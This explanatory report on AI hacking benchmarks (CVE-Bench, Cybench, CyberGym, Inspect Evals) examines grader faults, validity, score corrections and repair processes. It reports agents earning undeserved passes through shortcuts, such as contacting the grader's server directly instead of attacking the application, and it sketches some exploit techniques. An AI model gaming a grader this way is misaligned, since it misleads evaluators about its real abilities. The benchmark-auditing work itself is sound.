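A program called the grader runs next to the application and checks whether the agent has achieved a goal. The agent can pass without using the vulnerability that the authors had in mind. In one run, an agent received a description of a flaw in a payroll system, found an easier one in the login form and passed.

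Every task comes in two variants. In the zero-day variant, which simulates a vulnerability nobody has reported yet, the agent gets the application's address and the list of goals. In the one-day variant, it also gets the public description of the vulnerability.

Zhu and colleagues first tested three agent programs, all using GPT-4o, with five attempts per task. They reported a highest success rate of 13%, but their paper contradicts itself about whether the agents had the description. The introduction gives 13% with it, while the results section gives 13% without it and 25% with it. Kang, the head of the lab, gave about 15% with the description and 10% without in a short talk, *CVE-Bench*. The 13% is probably a rounded 12.5%, or five of 40 tasks. It describes a model from November 2024 and is now only of historical interest.

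### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) presented the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, who had led the work on CVE-Bench, co-wrote the paper. The team based the checklist on a survey of 17 agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and its own experience building benchmarks.

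The checklist separates two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Each condition can fail in two directions:

| | Undeserved pass | Undeserved failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A shortcut replaces the skill. In one CVE-Bench task, the administrator page opened without a login. | The task is impossible. In WebArena, a test of agents on websites, request limits stopped agents from finishing tasks. |
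| Outcome validity | The grader accepts a failed attempt. Two CVE-Bench tasks counted a failed login as a success. | The grader rejects a real success. CVE-Bench gives no credit for a serious attack outside its eight goals. |

A program with no skill can expose some of these faults. In 38% of the tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so a program that returned empty answers passed all of these tasks. It scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o.

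Zhu and colleagues assessed ten well-known benchmarks, including general coding tests, and found problems with task validity in seven and outcome validity in seven. They then used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench.

### Two errors in the grader

Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, their announcement of the new version, describe two main corrections.

| Goal | What the grader accepted before | What it accepts now | Tasks affected | Largest fall in success rate |
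|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the application contact a forbidden server | Any request that reached the server, including one from the agent itself | Only a request from the application | 3 | 10% |
| Extract data by timing the database's answers | A delay command in the database log, even if the database never ran it | Data from a specified column | 9 | 32.5% |

The first error broke task validity because the agent could contact the server directly without attacking the application. The authors noticed it when an agent based on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept passing one of the harder tasks. The checklist recommends investigating such surprising results in trial runs, since a weak agent that succeeds only on hard tasks has often found a shortcut.

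The second error broke outcome validity. In a time-based attack, the attacker tells the database to pause if a guess is true and learns the answer from the delay. The old grader searched the log for the pause command, but a database can log a query without running that part of it. Automatic SQL injection tools routinely send such commands while probing a site, so the old check probably favoured agents that used these tools.

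Kang had said in his talk that a human expert had vetted every task, and every task had a working exploit. But a working exploit only shows that a real attack is possible and that the grader recognises it. Finding undeserved passes also required attempts that should fail, like the insecure reference solutions in CWEval.

### How large the errors were

The falls of 10% and 32.5% are in percentage points. In the checklist paper, Zhu and colleagues describe the larger one, rounded to 33%, as "in absolute terms". They don't label the smaller one, but a chart in the paper shows the scores before and after. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the values from this chart in *CyberEvolver*, a study of agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. With five attempts, the best score fell from about 22.5% to about 12.5%, a drop of 10 points, or 44% of the original score.

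The scores fell by more than the number of tasks the authors list can explain. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so correcting nine tasks can lower a score by at most 22.5 points, and correcting three by at most 7.5. A fall of 32.5 points requires 13 tasks. The authors do not explain the difference. If they ran the agents again after each correction, chance could account for a task or two. The old timing check may also have wrongly passed agents on more than nine tasks. Nine tasks have a reference exploit that reads the database, but 24 of the applications have a separate database, and an agent can pass by achieving any goal the grader checks.

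The corrections also can't be applied to the scores published in March 2025, because neither 13% nor 25% can fall by 32.5 points. The authors must have measured that fall on other runs that started from a higher score. Fan and colleagues put the starting score at about 57.5% and the corrected one at about 12.5%. At least one of these readings must be inaccurate, because they differ by 45 points and the authors' maximum is 32.5.

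These errors may never have affected the published 13%. The March 2025 paper already describes the stricter rules, under which the agent has to hand over data from a secret table and the forbidden request has to come from the application. The checklist paper describes the revision as improving a benchmark "during development". The corrected score of 12.5% also matches the best one-day score that Fan and colleagues list for the original paper. But the announcement of version 2.0 presents both corrections as changes to how CVE-Bench "previously" graded attacks. The authors could settle this by stating which grader produced the 13%.

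### Other repairs in version 2.0

Several repairs in version 2.0 make repeated runs give the same result. Previously, the grader and the application started at the same time, and the outcome could depend on which was ready first. Version 2.0 removes this race and uses more cautious time limits and retry counts. It also pins the software package versions, so that later rebuilds install the same ones, and repairs a task that caused trouble on modern Linux systems.

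CVE-Bench's public code used to contain the secret values that agents have to find, which risked contamination. The containers now generate them at run time from a seed, a starting number that the user can set.

Three tasks use the same version of one AI application, which has several vulnerabilities, so an agent could solve more than one task with the same attack. The authors restricted what each copy of the application allows, so that the tasks now test different vulnerabilities. They also corrected the three faulty tasks in the first table and cut the set-up time to a quarter of what it was.

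Some of these repairs can raise scores, since an agent that used to fail because an application started slowly may now pass. The net effect of version 2.0 on an agent's score therefore combines increases and decreases, but the authors report only the two large falls.

### Version 2.1 and a remaining fault

According to Steel.dev's *CVE-Bench* page, version 2.1 appeared in January 2026 and replaced the goal of arbitrary file upload with remote code execution, which means running the attacker's own commands on the server. The old criterion seems to be the original goal of creating a file. This was the reference exploit for nine of the 40 tasks, so the change could matter as much as the correction to the timing check, despite the smaller step in the version number. The two changes differ in kind, because an agent that created a file in version 1 did what the task asked, whereas an agent that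 only put a delay command in the log did not.

Fan and colleagues found another fault in the WordPress tasks in version 2.1.0. The grader records the application's state at the start and counts later changes as the agent's work. But it could record that state before WordPress had finished setting up its database, and then count WordPress's own changes as the agent's. This resembles the start-up problem that the benchmark's authors had tried to fix in version 2.0. The new fault could affect up to 11 tasks, or 27.5 points. Fan and colleagues now delay the recording until WordPress has finished its setup.

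Other users of version 2.1.0 need the same repair unless the authors have adopted it. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the *CVE-Bench* repository to 10 January 2026. However, it had last checked the repository the next day, four months before Fan and colleagues published their study, so its entry would not show any later fix.

### What a correction does to an old score

A corrected score differs from the old one by the undeserved passes that disappear and the undeserved failures that become passes:

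corrected score = old score − (undeserved passes − undeserved failures) / number of tasks

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 40 tasks, 8 of them through a fault in the grader, and agent B passes 10, all by real attacks. The old scores are 30% and 25%. After the correction, A has 10% and B still has 25%. Subtracting an average error from every old score would not correct the ranking, because agents differ in how often they benefit from a fault.

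Some repairs to a benchmark let researchers correct old scores without a new run, but others do not. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised test of general programming, includes both types. The old test software failed if an agent had edited a particular file, and two models lost 44 runs as a result. Researchers who kept the answers can mark them again with the repaired software. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also added a missing requirement to the instructions for one task, and all five systems then solved it, though none had before. Correcting the old scores on that task requires a new run, because the agents had not known what to build.

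The corrected timing check in CVE-Bench needs new runs, even with complete records of the old ones, because the new grader requires data that agents had no reason to collect under the old version. One agent program in the original experiment was also instructed to stop only once the grader confirmed a success. A false pass would have ended its run early, although the agent might have completed the real attack in its remaining steps. Rescoring the old records under the new rule would then make the agent look worse than it was.

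New runs of the benchmark are fairly cheap for its authors. CVE-Bench reports average costs of 0.60 to 1.70 dollars per task, depending on the agent and the variant. Repeating the original experiment, with three agents, two variants and five attempts at each of the 40 tasks, would cost about 1,300 dollars in model fees. A user who has adapted the benchmark to other software also has to adapt the new version.

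### Who still uses version 1

Kang said in his talk that his lab had shared CVE-Bench with OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British AI safety institutes. OpenAI adopted it as one of three tests of hacking ability in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025). OpenAI uses it to judge whether a model can carry out attacks consistently, which is one of three skills the company looks for before it classes a model as "High" in cybersecurity. That level requires extra safeguards.

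In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* reported CVE-Bench scores of 90% for the new model and 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI cites version 1.0 of the benchmark, and its description of the set-up mentions neither of the two main corrections, which the benchmark's authors had described seven months earlier. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the rest to its own systems. That difficulty may also be why it kept the old version, though OpenAI gives no reason.

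The 90% could include undeserved passes. If OpenAI's 34 tasks included all 12 that the authors list for the two main errors, and the model passed all 12 only because of those errors, the corrected score would be about 55%. The true figure may be much closer to 90%, since a strong model can often complete the real attack too. The three-point difference from GPT-5.2-Codex is less reliable, because OpenAI ran each task three times and three points is only about three of those 102 runs.

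That small difference was part of OpenAI's case for a safety decision. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for the "High" level, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to pass its thresholds on all three tests. Here, undeserved passes would lead to more safeguards, and OpenAI presented the classification as a precaution. The same error would be more harmful in a test where a high score counts as evidence of safety.

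Fan and colleagues chose version 2.1.0 because of the errors in the original. They tested four open-weight models, first with a simple agent and then with CyberEvolver, which revises the agent after each failure. The table shows the best of the four, Kimi-K2.5, next to the results on version 1.

| System | Version | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of three agents, five attempts | Original | 10% or 13%, depending on the source | 12.5% to 25%, depending on the source |
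| GPT-5.3-Codex, one attempt | 1.0, 34 tasks | 90% | Not reported |
| Kimi-K2.5, simple agent, one attempt | 2.1.0 | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts | 2.1.0 | 37.5% | 45.0% |

The 90% and 18.3% scores come from different versions of the benchmark, but the models, agent software and set of tasks also differ, so nobody can tell from them how much of the 72-point gap comes from the grader. Steel.dev also lists a top score of about 47% for OpenAI's o3, without giving a source or version.

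None of the outside results that Fan and colleagues collected corrects an earlier score, and OpenAI's February figures show that at least one major user kept using the old grader. Readers do at least get a warning from the version number, unlike with CyberSecEval, because anyone who sees "CVE-Bench 1.0" can look up what the authors later corrected. OpenAI could find out how much the corrections matter by running GPT-5.3-Codex on both versions of the same 34 tasks.

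## Cybench and CyberGym: widely used tests that broke down or became too easy

AI developers have used both Cybench and CyberGym in system cards to measure how well agents can attack software. Cybench's creators planned to keep adding tasks, but the benchmark still has its original 40, and other groups now run partial or repaired copies of it. CyberGym lost most of its difficulty within a year, and the laboratory that made it then built a successor with different rules.

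### Forty contest puzzles

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In these contests, teams of security specialists attack programs or decode files prepared for the event to recover a hidden string, called the flag. An AI agent does the same from a command line and passes a task if it finds the flag.

In the task MOTP, for example, the agent attacks a website that asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. The source code provided to the agent reveals the username and password. The website checks the codes with PHP's loose equality operator, which treats the boolean value true as equal to almost any text. An agent that sends this value in place of the codes can log in and read the flag.

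According to competition records, the first human team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and 24 hours and 54 minutes. In the first experiment, which allowed agents 15 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven tasks (17.5%). No model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues knew that many contest puzzles fail to build or can't be solved after the contest ends, so they wrote a solution script for every task and had the project's software run these scripts automatically. Another check confirms that each task's server is running. These checks can reveal a broken task as long as someone keeps running them, but they can't detect whether a model has already seen the answer. The flags are fixed strings, and the paper prints the one for MOTP. CVE-Bench had a similar problem until version 2.0.

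The Cybench paper describes the benchmark as "designed to grow over time" and promises further updates. However, the Cybench website still lists 40 tasks, as does the separate leaderboard on Princeton's *Cybench* page. Members of the Stanford group later built BountyBench, a test based on vulnerabilities that companies had paid rewards for.

### Repaired copies and missing tasks

The British and American AI safety institutes ran Cybench on models before the models were released, and Anthropic used it in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang, Ji and colleagues mention both uses in *BountyBench*, and acknowledge that capture-the-flag benchmarks have had broken and unsolvable tasks, as well as test software that introduced its own vulnerabilities.

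The Cyber-Zero project, which developed a method for training security agents, published repaired copies of three such benchmarks, including Cybench. According to its Ecosyste.ms entry, the project converted the tasks to a common format and added container files where necessary.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) also repaired two other collections, InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench. It excludes nine InterCode-CTF tasks, seven of them because they connect to the original contest's servers, several of which have shut down. Cybench avoids this problem because it supplies its own servers in containers.

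*CTFusion* (2026) reports that 26 of the 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench needed attention:

| Problem | Tasks | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Missing container files | 9 | 6 |
| Inconsistent local set-up | 7 | 5 |
| Essential files lost | 5 | 0 |
| Oddities that seemed deliberate, such as fake flags | 5 | Left as they were |

The tasks that *CTFusion* repaired include three that *Cyber-Zero* had listed as faulty nine months earlier, so two groups had to diagnose the same faults.

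Some groups run only part of Cybench. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, include 38 of its tasks in a larger collection that their company, Alias Robotics, uses to test security agents. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), which compares four agent programs, uses 33. Neither list seems to include MOTP, the Cybench paper's worked example. At least five of the CAIBench tasks are missing from the CSI list, and three of those involve attacks on web applications, so the CSI list tests web skills less.

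Leaving out a few tasks can noticeably change a score on such a small benchmark. The two best agent programs in the 2026 comparison each solved 15 of 33 tasks, or 45%. If they had attempted all 40, their scores could have been anywhere from 37.5% to 55%. OpenAI's 34-task run of CVE-Bench has the same weakness. The choice of agent program also affects the score, and the weakest of the four solved only seven tasks.

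None of the four programs solved any of the remaining 16 tasks. One of these, Robust CBC, took the first human team to solve it almost 25 hours, but Sanz-Gómez and colleagues place another, Delulu, in the easiest of their five difficulty classes. When every program fails an easy task, the environment may be broken, but the programs may also have run out of time, because the comparison counts timeouts as failures. Running Cybench's solution script for Delulu on the same set-up would show whether the task still works.

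A score "on Cybench" can therefore come from the original, a repaired copy, a subset, or a port such as the one in Inspect Evals. That port runs the tasks with unrestricted network access, and users must acknowledge the security risks first. Readers need the task list and environment version behind each score to compare two of them.

### Reproducing 1,507 crashes

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *CyberGym* at the University of California, Berkeley. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, nearly 38 times as many tasks as Cybench. All are memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer, mostly in C and C++ programs.

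The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs many random inputs until one causes a crash. OSS-Fuzz keeps the crashing input and checks daily whether the developers have fixed the fault. When a check showed a fix, Wang and colleagues searched the previous day's changes for the first version that no longer crashed on the input. This gave them a vulnerable version, a fixed version and a patch for each task. They used GPT-4.1 to turn the developers' note on the patch into a short description of the vulnerability.

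At Level 1, the standard setting, the agent receives the description and the vulnerable source code, typically about 390,000 lines. It has to write an input that triggers the fault. In one example, the description explained that a function for reading MNG image files failed if a certain block of data was shorter than five bytes. The agent found the function, looked up the file format, built an image with a block that was too short, and adjusted it until the program crashed.

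The oracle runs the agent's input on both versions. Both include sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program at a memory error. The input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. Scoring is therefore automatic and needs few resources, and Wang and colleagues state that a pass shows the agent has reproduced the specific vulnerability.

Of CyberGym's other levels, Level 0 omits the description, Level 2 adds the report of the original crash, and Level 3 also includes the patch and the fixed source code. GPT-4.1's success rate was 3.5% at Level 0 and 9.4% at Level 1.

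### From 17.9% to above 90%

The best scores at Level 1 rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues; all tasks, at most 100 steps, extended reasoning off |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 22.0% | Wang and colleagues; 300 tasks, at most 100 steps, high reasoning |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos | 83.1% | Reported by depthfirst |
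| 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 85.3% | Ding and Wu; all tasks, four hours each, no step limit |
| 2026 | Several companies' systems | Above 90% | Companies' claims, reported by depthfirst |

The figures for Mythos and the newest systems appear in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by depthfirst, a security company that wants the industry to move to harder tests. Ding and Wu (2026) report the 85.3%, which they measured for a Z.ai model, in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. Their result makes the other high scores more believable because they had not built the model and they ran every task.

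The rise reflects more generous test settings as well as better models. At launch, Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for most models to save money. GPT-5 scored 7.7% on their 300-task sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Ding and Wu gave GLM-5.3 its maximum reasoning setting, a newer agent program and no limit on steps. Claude Sonnet 4 would probably also score above 17.9% under those conditions, though it is hard to believe it would come near 85%.

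Training on the answers could also have raised scores. Wang and colleagues compared vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older ones and 5.6% of the newer ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 142 newer tasks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Nobody can repeat this check on recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data run to May 2025, because CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from 21 April 2025.

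Running the full test costs about 3,000 dollars per model without extended reasoning, so some developers use a sample for routine work. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training security models, used a representative set of 200 tasks to track progress during development and all 1,507 for the published comparison. However, it took the scores for closed models from their developers, so the comparison mixes different agent programs and limits.

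A sample of the tasks is enough to detect large gains but not to rank the leading models. At a score of 85%, the margin of error is about 5 points either way with 200 tasks and about 2 points with 1,507.

### One model, two harnesses

In May 2026, Inspect Evals, the shared collection that also adapted CyberSecEval, published a run of GPT-4.1 on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. The original experiment tested the same model on the same number of tasks, so comparing the two results shows how much a score can depend on the harness.

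| | Original experiment | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 141 tasks (9.4%) | 175 tasks (11.6%) |
| Agent program | OpenHands | Agent within Inspect Evals |
| Limit | 100 steps | 202 messages, meant to match 100 steps |
| Extra software | Agent could install it | No internet access, but some security tools preinstalled |
| Command output | Standard setting | Higher size limit for some tasks |

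The port's score is 2.3 points higher, with 24% more successes counted. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time if the two runs were independent samples, so the set-up probably made some difference.

The port's lack of internet access should have lowered its score, but its preinstalled tools may have saved the agent steps. In the MNG example, the original agent used a step to install a program for inspecting the file. The agent program can also change which tasks a model solves. When Wang and colleagues tried GPT-4.1 in four agent programs, the scores were similar, but the four together solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. The tasks may also differ slightly, because Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed version of the software in 18 of them after finding that the original patches were incomplete.

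Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* page lists these differences in set-up but doesn't test them separately. Rerunning the port on a few hundred tasks with internet access, and then with OpenHands, would show which matters. The gap is small compared with the rise from 17.9% to 85.3%, but about the same size as the difference between Mythos and GLM-5.3.

Scores from the port before 3 April 2026 cannot be used for such comparisons. The port's scoring software tested the wrong input until it was fixed on that date, and the maintainers have declared all earlier results invalid.

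### What a pass near the ceiling means

Ding and Wu checked whether CyberGym's descriptions, patches and software versions agree with the original crash reports. They found inconsistencies in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 178 of these, the "fixed" version apparently still contains part of the original fault. In another 110, the description and patch both concern a different fault from the one in the crash report.

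An incomplete patch can make the oracle reject a correct answer. In one task from rawspeed, a library for reading camera files, the patch adds a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the matching code for green pixels. GLM-5.3's input triggered the right fault, but it also crashed the patched version, apparently through the code for green pixels, so the attempt counted as a failure.

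The oracle can also accept the wrong answer. One task from the text-layout library HarfBuzz concerns faulty tables for replacing characters, but GLM-5.3 crashed the code that reads a certain font format. The attempt passed because the developers had happened to repair that bug too before the fixed version came out.

To estimate how often this happens, Ding and Wu compared the crash caused by each of GLM-5.3's final answers with the original one:

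| Result of the final answer | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, intended fault | 1,187 | 78.8% |
| Pass, different fault | 89 | 5.9% |
| Pass, cause unclear | 10 | 0.7% |
| Crashes both versions, intended fault | 20 | 1.3% |
| Crashes both versions, different or unclear fault | 129 | 8.6% |
| No crash or no answer | 72 | 4.8% |

Requiring answers to trigger the intended fault lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Crediting the 20 rejected answers that also triggered that fault would raise it to 80.1%. Either way, the correction is more than twice the 2.2-point difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos. As with CVE-Bench, a reader can't simply subtract the same correction from another model's score.

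These estimates are uncertain. Ding and Wu accepted an answer automatically if its error type and the top three entries in its crash report matched the original. A language model judged nearly all the rest, and nobody has independently checked those judgements. The audit of the task materials had more human input. The same language model assessed every task twice, experts settled the 107 disagreements, and reviewers who couldn't see the labels checked 90 of the other 1,400 tasks. The reviewers changed two labels, both from inconsistent to consistent.

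Wang and colleagues had also checked quality by reviewing 300 tasks by hand. They found that their filter for informative descriptions was 96% precise, but they did not check whether those descriptions referred to the right fault.

Faults like these can make a benchmark uninformative before any system scores 100%. depthfirst noticed the same kinds of mismatch in its own research, and argues that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real ability. depthfirst has an interest in making this argument because it has built its own test and plans to publish the method, but Ding and Wu's audit supports it. Only 1,169 tasks have no known inconsistency. A system needs at least 1,357 passes to score 90%, so at least 188 of them must come from tasks with inconsistent materials. Many of those passes may still be genuine, as most of GLM-5.3's were.

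### Repair, harden or replace

Repairing CyberGym would make its scores more accurate, but it wouldn't make the test harder. If its maintainers removed the 338 inconsistent tasks, GLM-5.3's score would rise from 85.3% to 90.0%. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported a similar rise on Terminal-Bench, a general agent test, where fixes to the environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One fix installed a package whose absence had crashed the agent.

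When different groups repair a benchmark, they can also produce competing versions. Z.ai corrected the instructions of 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Buchanan and colleagues later repaired the same 11 for the official version 2.1, but used Z.ai's fix for only four.

A benchmark can be made harder without changing its tasks by giving the agent less help or scoring its answers more strictly. CyberGym's maintainers could count an answer as correct only if it triggers the intended fault, and anyone who has kept the agents' final answers could rescore them without new runs. This would lower GLM-5.3's score by only about 6 points.

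Moving from Level 1 to Level 0, which already exists, would be a bigger step, but withholding the description makes the oracle's weakness worse. An agent that searches freely may find a real vulnerability that is still present in the fixed version. The agent's input would then crash both versions, so the oracle would reject it.

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) replaced CyberGym with a new benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E*. Several of them, including Zhun Wang, Tianneng Shi and Dawn Song, had also built the original. The new benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, some of them taken from CyberGym's data. In its main setting, the agent has to find a vulnerability without a description, write an input that triggers it, and patch the code.

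| | CyberGym, Level 1 | CyberGym-E2E, main setting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives | Description and source code | Source code and a working build environment |
| It has to produce | A crashing input | A crashing input and a patch |
| Which fault counts | The one described | Any that the sanitizers detect |
| Comparison after the crash | The developers' fixed version | The agent's own patched version |
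| Check that the program still works | None | The developers' own tests |

The oracle applies the agent's patch, so an incomplete patch by the original developers can no longer cause a correct answer to fail. A separate check tests whether the agent's patch also stops the original crash. If it does, that suggests the agent found the intended fault. Shi and colleagues report the result of this check, but they also count finding a different fault as a success.

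The new design required much more preparation than the old one. Shi and colleagues used an agent to find and run each project's tests, and a human expert then reviewed the results. About 1,400 candidates remained after the first filter, but only 615 entered the initial set. Some patches that pass are still poor, including a few that only add a check where the program crashes and leave the underlying fault in the code.

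### What the replacement can and cannot continue

Shi and colleagues tested one generation of models on the first 615 tasks and the next generation on all 920. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and $10, except in the last row, which has no spending limit.

| Model | Tasks | Patch only, fault supplied | Find and patch any fault | Patch also stops the original crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
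| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 77.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 920 | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The patch-only setting, where the agent receives a crashing input and the crash report, was already close to saturation when the paper appeared. The main setting left more room for improvement, but the best score under the spending limit nearly tripled in one generation of models.

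The larger task set can't explain all of that increase. GPT-5.4 passed about 606 of the 920 tasks. Even if those included all 305 added tasks, it passed about 301 of the original 615, or 49%, compared with 22.6% for the best earlier model. The same calculation is inconclusive for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reporting their scores on the original 615 tasks separately would show whether the added tasks explain their increases, without new test runs.

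The spending limit also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost 25 points without it, because the model costs more per token and reaches the limit sooner. If a later group kept the 10-dollar limit after prices fell, its models would get more computing time than these had.

No column in this table continues the CyberGym series, which ran from 17.9% to 85.3%. The old score measures whether an agent can reproduce a fault from a description, which the new benchmark doesn't test. A fall from 83% on the old test to 66% on the new one would therefore not show whether models had become worse at that skill.

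The two benchmark papers also have no model in common that would link the old scores to the new ones. A later group could run the same models on both tests, preferably on vulnerabilities that appear in both, but it would have to choose the models carefully. The weakest models of 2025 would probably score near zero on the new test, and the strongest of 2026 are near the ceiling of the old one. Claude Opus 4.5 and its contemporaries, which scored about 20% on the new test, may be the best candidates, though Shi and colleagues already had to leave Gemini 3 Pro out of one analysis because Google had deprecated it.

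## Inspect Evals: one team maintaining many benchmarks

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 120 benchmarks that run on the same software. It includes versions of CyberSecEval 4, CVE-Bench, Cybench and CyberGym. One small team maintains the collection, whereas most other repairs to security benchmarks come from the original authors or from whoever needs the benchmark next.

### From example code to a shared collection

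Inspect is a software framework for testing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. Every Inspect evaluation has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the prompts and expected answers, the solver produces the model's answer, and the scorer is the oracle that judges it. Porting an existing benchmark means rewriting it in this form, so that users can run it on any supported model with one command.

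The collection also began in May 2024, as a set of examples for the framework. AISI announced it that November in partnership with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, AISI's JJ Allaire explained that many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. Cybench was among the first benchmarks ported. The collection had more than 70 benchmarks by mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026.

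AISI began paying Arcadia Impact to manage Inspect Evals in January 2025. Jay Bailey, the project's technical lead, said in an online comment that a different team runs Inspect itself, and mentioned a reorganisation. By September 2026, Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for testing advanced AI, was maintaining Inspect Evals.

### Checking ports against published results

Three of Arcadia's staff describe the project's first eight months in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). To keep up with new benchmarks, they organised volunteer engineers into groups of five to ten, which each worked for five weeks under one project manager. Each volunteer first wrote a plan for porting a benchmark, including how to score and verify it. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began, and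 the code afterwards. Someone also read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. This can reveal broken tools, which lower scores, and shortcuts, which raise them.

The volunteers then ran a leading model on the port and compared its score with the published one. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common, because benchmark papers often leave out details such as the randomness setting or the exact model service used.

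Volunteers were supposed to run the whole benchmark if they could afford to. Otherwise they took a random sample of 10–20% of the tasks, or as many as $100 would pay for. Such samples make the 5% rule unreliable. Suppose the published score is 50%, the sample has 100 tasks, and "5%" means five percentage points. A perfectly faithful port would fail the check about 27% of the time by chance, and a faulty port with a true score of 60% would pass about 18% of the time.

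A small sample gave a misleading result in an early run of the CyberGym port. GPT-4.1 solved seven of ten tasks, but only about 12% of tasks in the later run on the full benchmark. The ten were not a random sample, since Wang and colleagues had described five of them as easy.

Agent benchmarks are harder to check because they have few tasks and a model may fail every one in the sample. When that happened, Abbas and colleagues required volunteers to read the logs and look for obvious faults they could fix.

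### How many times to repeat a task

Abbas and colleagues also worked out how many attempts per task are worth paying for. They take 100 random tasks, run the model ten times on each, and look for a number of attempts *K* such that

E[*σᵢ*²] / *K* ≪ Var(*x̄*).

Here *σᵢ*² is the variance between attempts at task *i*, and E[*σᵢ*²] is its average over all tasks. Var(*x̄*) is the variance between the tasks' average scores. Once the left side is much smaller than the right, further attempts add little.

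Suppose a model always passes 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, always fails another 40, and passes the remaining 20 half the time. The average variance between attempts is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the variance between tasks is 0.20. Averaging five attempts per task reduces the first figure to 0.01, a twentieth of the second. The standard error of the overall score is 5.0 points with one attempt and 4.6 with five. Reducing it below 4.5 would require more tasks, however many attempts the model had.

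Comparing two models task by task can give a more precise result from the same runs. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 points, so B might be the better model. But if A solved 12 tasks that B failed and B solved two that A failed, a task-by-task comparison gives an interval of about 3 to 17 points, which favours A. This calculation needs the result for every task, which most papers don't publish.

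Abbas and colleagues found that much of the work had to be repeated. Their automatic checks covered only basic functions, so someone had to redo the manual tests whenever a port changed. Other organisations were also paying to reproduce the same scores, and Abbas and colleagues proposed a shared database of trusted results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) has since introduced a common format for results and the settings used to produce them, along with a public dataset that anyone can add to.

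### A correction, from the report to the next result

A correction now goes through five steps:

1. Under the policy in UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), a user who finds a fault opens an issue on GitHub and uploads logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers read the logs to find the cause and judge how serious it is.
2. A maintainer or an approved contributor changes the task. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires new tests for any substantial change to the logic, and a trial run on a few tasks from start to finish. A language model gives the change a first review before a person does.
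3. The task's version label rises. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, a label such as 3-D has a number for changes that could affect results and a letter for changes in how users call the task. A scoring fix would turn 3-D into 4-D. Renaming a setting would turn it into 3-E.
4. The contributor adds a dated entry to the benchmark's own changelog. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* also requires a line in the changelog for the whole collection.
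5. Inspect records the new label in the log of every later run, together with the versions of Inspect and Inspect Evals.

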